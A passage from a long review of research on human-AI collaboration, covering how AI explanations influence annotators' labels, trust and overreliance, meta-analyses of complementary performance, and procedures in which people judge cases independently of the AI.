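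Disagreement is informative only if people form their judgements separately. When people correct a model's explanations, they see the model's reasons before they give their own. In *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, Buck, Knehr and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in a randomised online experiment where participants gave feedback to an image classifier. The control group saw only the classifier's predictions, and the other group also saw explanations of them.

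Explanations made people engage more with the task and give feedback that more closely resembled the AI's reasoning. The degree of resemblance varied with confidence. This resemblance isn't necessarily a fault, because a correct explanation can point people to evidence they would have accepted anyway, but it does harm when people repeat a wrong explanation.

In the face-detection experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, some of the boxes the system gave as evidence were in the wrong place. Even after people had checked the boxes, those that had started in the wrong place covered less of the face than the others, so people's answers evidently still depended on where the system had put the box.

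A written argument can change people's judgments even on questions of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two tests, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. For each question, people rated the plausibility of the right answer and one wrong answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They saw an argument by GPT-4o for the answer they were rating, one against it, or both. The arguments gave no new facts. For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the argument against "bedroom" was that people often share bedrooms.

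| Argument shown | Social IQA, right answer | Social IQA, wrong answer | CommonsenseQA, right answer | CommonsenseQA, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| For the answer | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Against the answer | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating whether it was right or wrong, and by more than a point when it was right. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. The ratings without arguments come from an earlier study, so different raters may also account for some of the drop. The comparison between arguments for and against avoids this problem and shows differences of 0.6 to 1.1 points.

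In Social IQA, a wrong answer with an argument in its favour scored 2.8 on average, and a right answer with an argument against it scored 2.7. No participant saw the two side by side, but these averages suggest that a model could remove most people's preference for the right answer just by arguing for the wrong one. The 17 language models that rated the same answers were also easy to sway, so replacing the annotators with models would not solve the problem.

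### Why shared influence is worse than individual error

Developers collect several answers per item because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. If all five instead follow the same AI explanation, which is also right 80% of the time, each annotator is as accurate as before, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. They also agree perfectly, so a high alpha would make these labels look more trustworthy than the independent ones.

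Training on such answers can preserve the model's mistakes. If the hiring model's explanation names the university email address and the expert comes to see the address as a sign of a serious applicant, the expert won't make the correction that would have removed the shortcut. Measures of plausibility also lose their value, because a model's highlights will match people's better if people chose theirs after seeing the model's, even though the model hasn't changed.

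Good AI help can still improve labels. In Liu and colleagues' work, guides that a language model wrote for annotators led to a better reward model. But Liu and colleagues could measure the benefit on separate benchmarks, and a developer who has no such test can't easily tell whether the AI helped the annotators or they just imitated it. One precaution is to have some annotators give their label and reason before they see any AI output, and to compare their answers with everyone else's. This takes extra time, and people who work without the model's explanation can't direct their effort at its errors.

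### Whether giving feedback changes trust

Correcting a model draws attention to its mistakes, which might make people trust it less. Donald Honeycutt, Mahsan Nourani and Eric Ragan reported such an effect in 2020. They examined it further with three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. In all three, the system stayed 80% accurate whatever people did.

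| Experiment | Participants | Task | Effect of richer feedback on trust | Perceived accuracy over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 crowd workers | Finding faces in photographs | Not significant | Fell |
| 2 | 144 crowd workers | Sorting history and computer science texts | Not significant | Rose |
| 3 | 94 students | The same texts, in varying order | Not significant | Rose |

In the first experiment, some participants only said whether the system was right, while others also redrew its boxes around faces. The researchers also told half the groups that the system was learning from their feedback, but this made no significant difference to any measure. People who redrew boxes were more likely than the other participants to think that the system had got worse. The difference in their estimates of its accuracy just missed statistical significance, and their trust did not differ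 significantly.

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy on tasks with objective answers. Most of the support for that claim comes from the 2020 study. The new experiment isn't a fully separate test because it reuses that study's data for two of its four groups.

In the text experiments, some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the predicted topic, and some corrected both the topic and the list of five words behind the prediction. The kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy or how relevant people found the system's words. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan suggest that choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so people feel they are shaping the system rather than correcting its mistakes. However, they didn't vary subjectivity on its own. The text system also gave explanations,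 unlike the face detector, so either difference could account for the results.

The more reliable finding is that people perceived changes that never happened. People, including those who gave no feedback, thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better. A user's impression that a model is learning from corrections is therefore weak evidence that it is.

### Doctors who learned while labelling

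Taking part in a model's training can also make people better annotators. In *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction*, Cha (2025) had 127 doctors label chest X-rays for a small neural network. None was a radiologist, and they averaged about three years of clinical experience. Of the 127, 62 separated normal from abnormal images, and the other 65 had the harder task of telling fluid in the lungs from pneumonia.

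The doctors completed four rounds. In each, they took a 20-image test, studied seven images from the network's training data for 12 seconds each, and then labelled 30 new images, which Cha used to retrain the network. Half the doctors, chosen at random, saw the true labels of the seven images, while the others saw the same kind of images without labels.

The two halves started out equally accurate. By the fourth test, the doctors who saw true labels were significantly more accurate, after studying only 21 images for about four minutes in total. Their networks also ended up more accurate. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each half.

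| Task | Advantage of the doctors | Advantage of their networks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Fluid or pneumonia | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The network already had the true labels that the doctors studied, so the doctors' own labels gave it information beyond those examples. Cha repeated the experiment with neural networks that learned from the examples in place of the doctors, but their labels did not meaningfully help the main network. Cha concludes that people generalise from a few examples in a way that the networks could not. However, the replacement networks were also less accurate than the doctors, which may be enough to explain the difference.

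The study suggests that a few minutes of examples with known answers can improve labels. Unlike the arguments in Palta and colleagues' study, these examples gave people correct information that they could apply to new cases. The doctors gave no reasons and saw no AI explanations, so the study didn't test the effects of either.

### Asking for reasons to get better labels

Reasons can improve a label before any model uses them. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some gave only a judgement, while others also had to paste in two or three supporting sentences from the page. Five workers judged each of 700 pages under each design, and the researchers compared their answers with existing expert labels.

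They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which resembles alpha:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

| Measure, with answers reduced to relevant or not | Judgement only | Judgement and quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |

The researchers did not use the quotations to calculate any of these figures. Having to find a quotation may have made workers read more carefully. It may also have discouraged cheating, because giving a random answer with a believable quotation takes about as much effort as answering honestly. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second matters more, asking for quotations would improve trusted experts' answers less than those of anonymous workers.

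The size of the improvement is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. If single workers were right 65% of the time, worked independently and agreed as often as a kappa of 0.61 implies, a majority of five could be right at most about 75% of the time, but the paper reports 86% for simple majority voting. The figures for workers who gave quotations have a similar inconsistency. Results were still better on every measure when workers were asked for a quotation.

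Giving a quotation added little time for workers who kept at the task. Those who completed at least 20 judgements eventually averaged 29 seconds per judgement with a quotation and 27 without. They were only 8% of the workers but produced about half of the judgements. Zaidan and colleagues had found that highlighting roughly doubled annotation time, but their annotators marked many phrases in each review, while these workers needed to quote only one short passage. At the speeds of experienced workers, three judgements with quotations take 87 seconds and reach nearly 90% accuracy, while five without take 135 seconds and reach 86%.

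Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, point out that both tasks in this comparison paid five cents, so workers who expected the quotation to take longer may have avoided that task, given up or rushed. If careless workers left, part of the improvement came from who did the task rather than how they did it. A developer might welcome that effect, but it wouldn't carry over to a fixed team of annotators.

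Workers who judged a page accurately tended to quote similar passages, so McDonnell and colleagues tried discarding judgements whose quotations resembled nobody else's. For each page, they found the most similar pair of quotations, rounded that similarity down to the nearest 10%, and kept every judgement whose quotation was at least that similar to another. The accuracy of the combined judgements rose from 92% to 96%.

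In a third design, reviewers saw one worker's judgement and quotation and could confirm or change the judgement. The first workers were right 78% of the time. One reviewer raised this to 85%, and four reviewers together raised it to 96% without making any correct judgements wrong. People evidently don't always copy the reasoning they see. These reviewers also had to explain in their own words why they agreed or disagreed, which may have helped them judge for themselves.

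A recorded reason also lets others audit a label. In a pilot study, the crowd's judgements matched those of one of the researchers but not the official labels of an older test collection. The official labels came without reasons, so the researchers never found out why they differed. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) later used the quotation design to study such disagreements on a larger scale, with about 25,000 crowd judgements of 5,000 document-topic pairs.

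These methods suit tasks where one answer is better than the rest. The HateXplain annotators also had to mark their evidence, but their alpha for labels was still only 0.42. On a task like this, discarding people whose evidence is unusual could remove a legitimate minority view, for example if one person recognises a coded insult the others miss.

Most of the training experiments with highlights would not have detected whether highlighting improved the labels. They train one model with the highlights and one without, but give both the same labels, often from the people who did the highlighting. If marking the evidence made those labels more accurate, both models benefited, and the comparison understates the benefit of asking for reasons.

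## Joint decisions when the AI explains itself

Developers show explanations to help people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, which would often make joint decisions better than those of the person or the AI alone. In experiments, people usually decide better with an AI's help than without it. Explanations often make them accept more of the AI's answers, including wrong ones, but have rarely made joint decisions more accurate. The clearest exceptions are tasks where an explanation lets a person check the answer quickly.

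### How researchers measure joint performance

The standard experiment gives the same cases to three groups. One group decides alone, another sees the AI's answer, often with its confidence, before making the final decision, and the third also sees an explanation. Researchers also score the AI's own answers.

The difference between the two groups with AI help is the effect of the explanation. Testing for complementary performance also requires the AI's own score. Without it, a study can't show whether people would have done better by following the AI.

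Complementary performance is possible only if the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases. The table shows two ways their mistakes could overlap when the expert judges 75 of 100 CVs correctly and the model judges 80 correctly.

| CVs | Expert is right only where the model is too | Mistakes mostly on different CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 60 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 20 |
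| Only the expert right | 0 | 15 |
| Neither right | 20 | 5 |
| Best possible joint result | 80 | 95 |

In the first case, the expert can't do better than the model by choosing between their two verdicts. In the second, the expert and the model disagree on 35 CVs. An expert who always sides with the model gets 20 of these right, for a total of 80. To do better, the expert must get at least 21 right, which requires some ability to tell when the model is wrong.

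Explanations can lead an expert to accept more of the model's answers without improving their joint accuracy. Suppose that without explanations, the expert accepts the model's verdict on 16 of the 20 CVs where only the model is right and on 6 of the 15 where only the expert is right. Together they get 60 + 16 + 9 = 85 CVs right. If explanations raise those numbers to 18 and 8, the total is 60 + 18 + 7, which is still 85, because two more errors from overreliance offset the two extra correct decisions.

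### An AI about as accurate as its users

Early studies often reported that explanations helped, but they used an AI that was far more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of detecting fake hotel reviews. People alone were 51% accurate, people with the AI and its explanations were 75% accurate, and the AI alone was 87% accurate. In such a study, anything that makes people defer to the AI looks like an improvement.

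Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They learned the right answer after each case. On the reviews, they earned a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they couldn't achieve by always following the AI.

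| Task | Cases | People alone, in a pilot | AI alone | Relative gain from seeing the AI's answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% | About 9% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% | 2.2% |
| Logic questions | 20 | 67% | 65% | 20.1% |

The gains are relative to people who worked alone in the main experiment. On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone.

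The researchers then tried several kinds of explanation. For the reviews, some participants saw the words that most supported the AI's answer, and others saw words supporting each answer. An adaptive version showed words for both answers only when the AI was less confident. In another adaptive version, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases. For the logic questions, the explanations were short written reasons that the researchers based on a test preparation book.

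None of these explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing people only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% when people also saw words that supported the AI's answer. Because each group had about 100 people with fairly similar scores, a true benefit of much more than one percentage point is unlikely on this task.

The overall change was small because larger effects in opposite directions partly offset each other. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a reader who sees the positive opening of a review highlighted may stop before reaching the negative ending. Palta and colleagues found that arguments for wrong answers have a similar effect on annotators.

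For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. There were also few book reviews that people found hard and the AI got right, which helps explain why the AI's answers helped so little on this task.

The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but this didn't significantly raise accuracy, which also depends on whether people who doubt the AI's answer can find a better one.

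The phrases and reasons that the researchers chose are the most relevant to human input, because they are human rationales attached to an AI's answers. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the researcher's phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. But the first group's decisions were not significantly more accurate. Training a model to give more human-like explanations may therefore please its users without improving their decisions.

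### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) argues that explanations improve joint decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a person deciding whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

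An AI can be useful even if it is less accurate than the person, as long as the person can check its answers. Suppose an AI can find routes through 60 of 100 mazes, and a person alone can find 70. The person can check the AI's routes, keep the 60 that work, and try the other 40 mazes. If the person solves those at the usual rate of 70%, that adds 28, for a joint total of 88.

The drawn path helps even if it doesn't show how the AI found it. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions, although it may help developers find faults in a model. By contrast, when a model predicts that someone will reoffend, a faithful list of the features behind the prediction shows a judge what influenced the model, but not whether the prediction is correct.

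Even in a maze, some answers are easier to check than others. A valid path proves that the answer is "yes", but a blocked path doesn't prove "no", because there may be another route. Answers to factual questions are often easy to check if the AI quotes a trusted source. Highlighted words in a review are less conclusive, since the rest of the review may outweigh them.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a list of 29 combinations of study and task. In five, explanations that let people check the AI's answer led to complementary performance: the maze task, two tasks with factual questions, and two with multiple-choice questions in which the AI explained itself interactively. In three others, including the reviews and logic questions from Bansal and colleagues, people with the AI also did better than either alone, but they did so without explanations too. The remaining 21 did not show complementary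 performance.

This pattern fits the argument but is weaker evidence than a direct test. The results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, and the tasks differed in many other ways. One of the five supporting cases, a trivia study, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included Fok and Weld, had earlier counted it among the studies without complementary performance, and noted that it didn't report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used. A stronger test would vary how easily people can check an explanation while keeping the task and the AI's answers the same.

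### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

Language models can now show users pages of reasoning. Reading it might help a person notice what the AI has left out, such as how a candidate behaved in an interview. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who acted as hiring managers.

Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula generated the correct hiring decisions and gave personality fit the most weight. The participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, learned from the same ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not see it.

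Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but didn't find out which ones were correct. Some saw only the recommendation, some saw one line of reasoning that led to it, and some saw three.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, person also knows personality fit | Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit |
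|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about 4 points more often, even when they knew the AI lacked the most important fact. They also gained less from knowing that fact. Brief reasoning affected agreement about as much as extensive reasoning, so shortening the reasoning would probably not solve the problem.

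Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning crowds out knowledge that only the person has. The effect was partial, since people who saw extensive reasoning still kept about four fifths of the gain. Part of the difference may also come from the first 20 candidates, where the AI was more accurate than people. People who saw its reasoning became slightly more accurate by following it, which left them less room to improve later. Their smaller gain doesn't by itself mean their final decisions were worse than those of people who saw no reasoning.

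The task was also artificial, and participants could not tell the AI what it was missing. Deliberation systems are designed to let people do this by exchanging reasons with the AI.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations complemented people's private information instead of crowding it out. The explanations made people's decisions more accurate, although people undervalued them. In Chan's main experiment, participants used an AI's predictions to make lending decisions. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. Measured only by profit, this would be a loss, but the participants may have been trying to be fair.

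### Confident words and flawed reasons

Whether people notice errors in an AI's reasoning is a separate question from whether the reasoning improves their decisions. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions each, along with a language model's answers and explanations of its reasoning. The researchers put a factual or logical error into half of the explanations and varied whether they ended with a sentence expressing confidence, one expressing doubt, or neither.

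| Version | Share of answers people accepted |
|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| Confident sentence | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Doubtful sentence | 84% |

People did respond to errors, but one sentence about confidence affected acceptance more than the correctness of the reasoning did, even though the sentence was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. Showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

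The high acceptance of flawed reasoning isn't necessarily overreliance. In the example Sun and colleagues print, the model correctly answers that Miami isn't on the American West Coast, but its reasoning places Miami in California. A person who knows the geography should accept the answer and reject the reasoning. The study also had no group that answered alone, so it measured trust and acceptance, not joint performance.

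A larger experiment tested explanations in real work. MIT Solve runs competitions for ideas that address social problems, and its reviewers first screen out weak submissions. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries to a global health challenge. Each person worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons.

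With AI help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Written reasons made no significant difference to how often they followed the AI on objective criteria, but on criteria that depended on personal judgement, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts were affected as much as other screeners. The AI's reasons for these subjective judgements are hard to check and may not reflect how it reached them.

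Screeners who clicked more while considering an AI recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it. Close attention may have led them to question the AI, or they may have looked for more information because they already disagreed.

A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and also assesses their quality. AI improved screening, but adding written reasons to its recommendations brought no further benefit. There were signs that reasons led people to reject more ideas that were unconventional but had high potential. According to a passage quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, however, only recommendations without reasons improved quality. In both accounts, the reasons increased compliance without improving decisions.

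DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of primary care physicians and laypeople. The study suggests that adding explanations can sometimes do more harm than good.

### Results pooled across experiments

Individual experiments use particular tasks and AI systems, so researchers have also pooled their results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

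They used Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples, to compare accuracy, error and quality on one scale. Here, g is the gap between joint performance and the baseline, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between participants). If people with the AI average 78% accuracy, the AI alone scores 80% and the standard deviation is 8 points, g is −0.25. Values around 0.2 are conventionally considered small, and values around 0.5 medium.

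| Results included | Joint performance against the better of the two alone | Joint performance against the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| With AI explanations | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| Without AI explanations | −0.21 | 0.65 |

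On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but the pairs didn't achieve complementary performance, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Pairs did better at creating content than at making decisions, but only 34 results concerned content, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was not significantly different from zero.

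The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, who used an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

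These experiments mostly predate widespread use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The average effect of combining a person with AI was 0.53 compared with the person alone, and −0.35 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 results included the AI's performance alone, so most of these studies can't show whether the person improved on it.

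In the newer analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone. This is weak evidence that explanations help people judge an AI's answers, because when the AI is more accurate than they are, people can improve just by accepting more of its answers, right or wrong. The analysis reports no such link with complementary performance. It finds better results on both measures when the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

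### What an average can establish

Pooled results show that pairing a person with an AI doesn't guarantee complementary performance, but they are much less informative about any particular system. In the 2024 analysis, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, joint performance beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 results (44%).

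The averages also can't isolate the effect of explanations, because the results with explanations came from a different mix of tasks, people and AI systems than those without. If researchers tended to add explanations on harder tasks, for example, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Bansal and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point, because it randomly assigned people to see explanations or not on the same cases.

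Average accuracy can also be the wrong goal. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy if its doctors catch rare but very harmful mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend measures that account for how serious different errors are, as well as time and money.

### Learning when to trust the AI

The pooled evidence is also limited because most participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 included outcome feedback, which tells participants the right answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of 30 cases and no practice. Under these conditions, people can't learn which of the AI's explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

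Berger and colleagues used a different statistical model to compare joint performance with the better of the person and the AI alone.

| Results included | Estimated g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations were associated with worse joint performance when people had no feedback, and perhaps with better performance when they did. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn how to use explanations to judge the AI's reliability. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals.

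The evidence for a combined benefit is limited. Only 24 results had both explanations and feedback, and their interval includes zero. None of the 74 papers randomly varied feedback, so studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

Bansal and colleagues' experiment is an important test of this idea because participants received feedback after every case, yet explanations still didn't improve their decisions. The experiment included 11 combinations of task and explanation, so it may supply a large share of the 24 results. Joint performance was high in all 11, but people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence did about as well. The positive average for explanations with feedback could therefore partly reflect a well-matched person and AI. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that randomly gives or withholds both explanations and feedback, over enough cases for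 people to learn.

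## Joint decisions when people supply their own judgements and reasons

An AI explanation gives a person information about the model, but it can't add facts that only the person knows. People can contribute those facts by judging a case separately from the AI, correcting details it got wrong, or discussing their reasons with it. On ten datasets, separate judgements led to more accurate decisions than AI advice did, but many cases needed a second person. Corrections have helped real users only under certain conditions. In one experiment, people who stated and discussed their reasons decided more accurately than people who saw ordinary AI explanations. They also took seven times as long, so the improvement may have come from the extra time rather than the reasons.

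### What the person has to know

Adding a person's input to a model's output can improve decisions only if the input contains useful information that the output lacks. In the hiring example, an expert who points out a candidate's PhD adds nothing if the model has already given it the right weight, but an expert who has interviewed the candidate may have useful information that the model wasn't given.

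Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this complementary information as a difference between two payoffs:

value of the person's input = R(model's output and person's input) − R(model's output)

R is the average payoff that an ideal decision-maker would get using the information in brackets. This decision-maker knows how likely each outcome is, given that information, and always makes the choice with the highest expected payoff.

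Guo and colleagues illustrate the idea with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting wet, 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, and none for making the right choice. Suppose a model forecasts a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. The person can also look at the sky.

| Information | Days | Days with rain | Best choice | Total cost |
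|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 100 | 30 | Leave the umbrella | 3,000 |
| Forecast and clear sky | 60 | 6 | Leave the umbrella | 600 |
| Forecast and cloudy sky | 40 | 24 | Take the umbrella | 800 |

Looking at the sky cuts the total penalty from 3,000 points to 1,400, saving 16 points a day. If the forecast had already taken the clouds into account, rain would be equally common under cloudy and clear skies on these days, and looking up would save nothing. Looking up would also save nothing if it rained on 32% of the cloudy days and slightly under 30% of the clear ones. With these penalties, the best choice is to leave the umbrella at home whenever the chance of rain is below one in three, so looking up would never change the decision.

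To estimate the value from data, the researchers trained one predictor on the model's output and another on both that output and the person's input, then compared the payoffs. They did this for chest X-rays, predicting blood test results. Radiologists' written reports added information to all five image models tested, and each model added information to the reports. But nobody made joint decisions in this test, so it shows only how much an ideal decision-maker could gain.

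Real people may gain much less from an AI's help than its predictions make possible. On a set of videos, some of them deepfakes, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people decided with the AI's help, their decisions contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions alone.

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people guessed house prices, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers used two models of similar accuracy, but one had two extra features, which they had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. This model could therefore add more information to people's guesses, but it lowered their average error by only 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other.

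The difference grew to 6.9 points against 5.3 when the explanation highlighted the features through which the model added most to what people typically knew. The averages imply that under the other conditions, the model with less to add helped slightly more, by about 6.3 points against 5.9. Complementary information was therefore not enough by itself, and people seemed to need help finding it. The researchers chose the highlights using guesses they had collected earlier from other people, so human judgements contributed to the better explanation.

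### Judging before the AI or apart from it

The simplest input is the person's own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. A common form of cognitive forcing asks people for their own decision before showing them the AI's. In an experiment with 199 people, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with two simple kinds of AI explanation. But less overreliance doesn't guarantee better decisions, because people who become more sceptical may also reject the AI's correct answers.

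Other ways of prompting people to think have had mixed results. According to *First Impressions* (2026), Li and colleagues found that combining AI explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate in a diabetes prediction task. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), asking people to reflect on their own confidence hardly changed how they relied on the AI.

Recording people's answers at each step of a decision shows which step affected their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved reasoning problems alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation, and could revise their answers along the way. Their accuracy rose after they saw the AI's answer and levelled off after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

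People who answer first still have to decide what to do when the AI disagrees. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, consider this the main weakness of placing the human decision after the AI's output, because people are poor at telling right advice from wrong. They propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
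2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer decides it.

In the earlier example where mistakes fell mostly on different CVs, the expert and the model were both right on 60 of 100 CVs and disagreed on 35. If a second expert is right on 75% of those 35, that adds about 26 correct decisions, for a total of about 86.

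Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. On all ten, it was more accurate than giving one person AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points. Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 versions in which the AI explained its answer. The procedure was more accurate than 11 of these, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. All three were in the fake hotel review dataset, where the second person was little more accurate than chance.

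The gain came from the roughly one-third of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The table applies the paper's average rates to 100 cases and adds a third policy for comparison.

| Disagreements in 100 cases | Right if the first person sees the AI's advice | Right if a second person decides | Right if the AI always decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 where the AI is right | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21 |
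| 13 where the AI is wrong | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Total | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21 |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. The second person agreed with the AI far more often, which helped overall because the AI was usually right. But on average, following the AI in every disagreement would have worked just as well. The procedure is therefore clearly better than showing people the AI's advice, but its average advantage is weak evidence of complementary performance. It did beat the AI on the datasets where people with advice already beat it.

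The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of independence, because the procedure uses two people and the advice condition uses one. In five datasets, the researchers could compare second people of different ability. The procedure did 1 to 3 points worse than giving the first person AI advice when the second person was weak, and 6 to 17 points better when the second person was strong. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a second opinion. A fairer test would give people with AI advice a second opinion as often as the procedure used one, which was in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers calculated the procedure's results by pairing answers that people had already given in other studies, so this work doesn't show how it performs live.

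### Correcting the facts behind an answer

People can share more of what they know by changing a model's concept scores than by giving a separate answer. This is possible with concept bottleneck models, the kind that Enouen and Galhotra retrained, which predict an answer from those scores. Suppose a hiring model scores a candidate 0.2 for "independent researcher", and an expert who knows the candidate's work changes the score to 1. The model then recalculates its verdict. Unlike explanation corrections used for training, this change affects only the current case.

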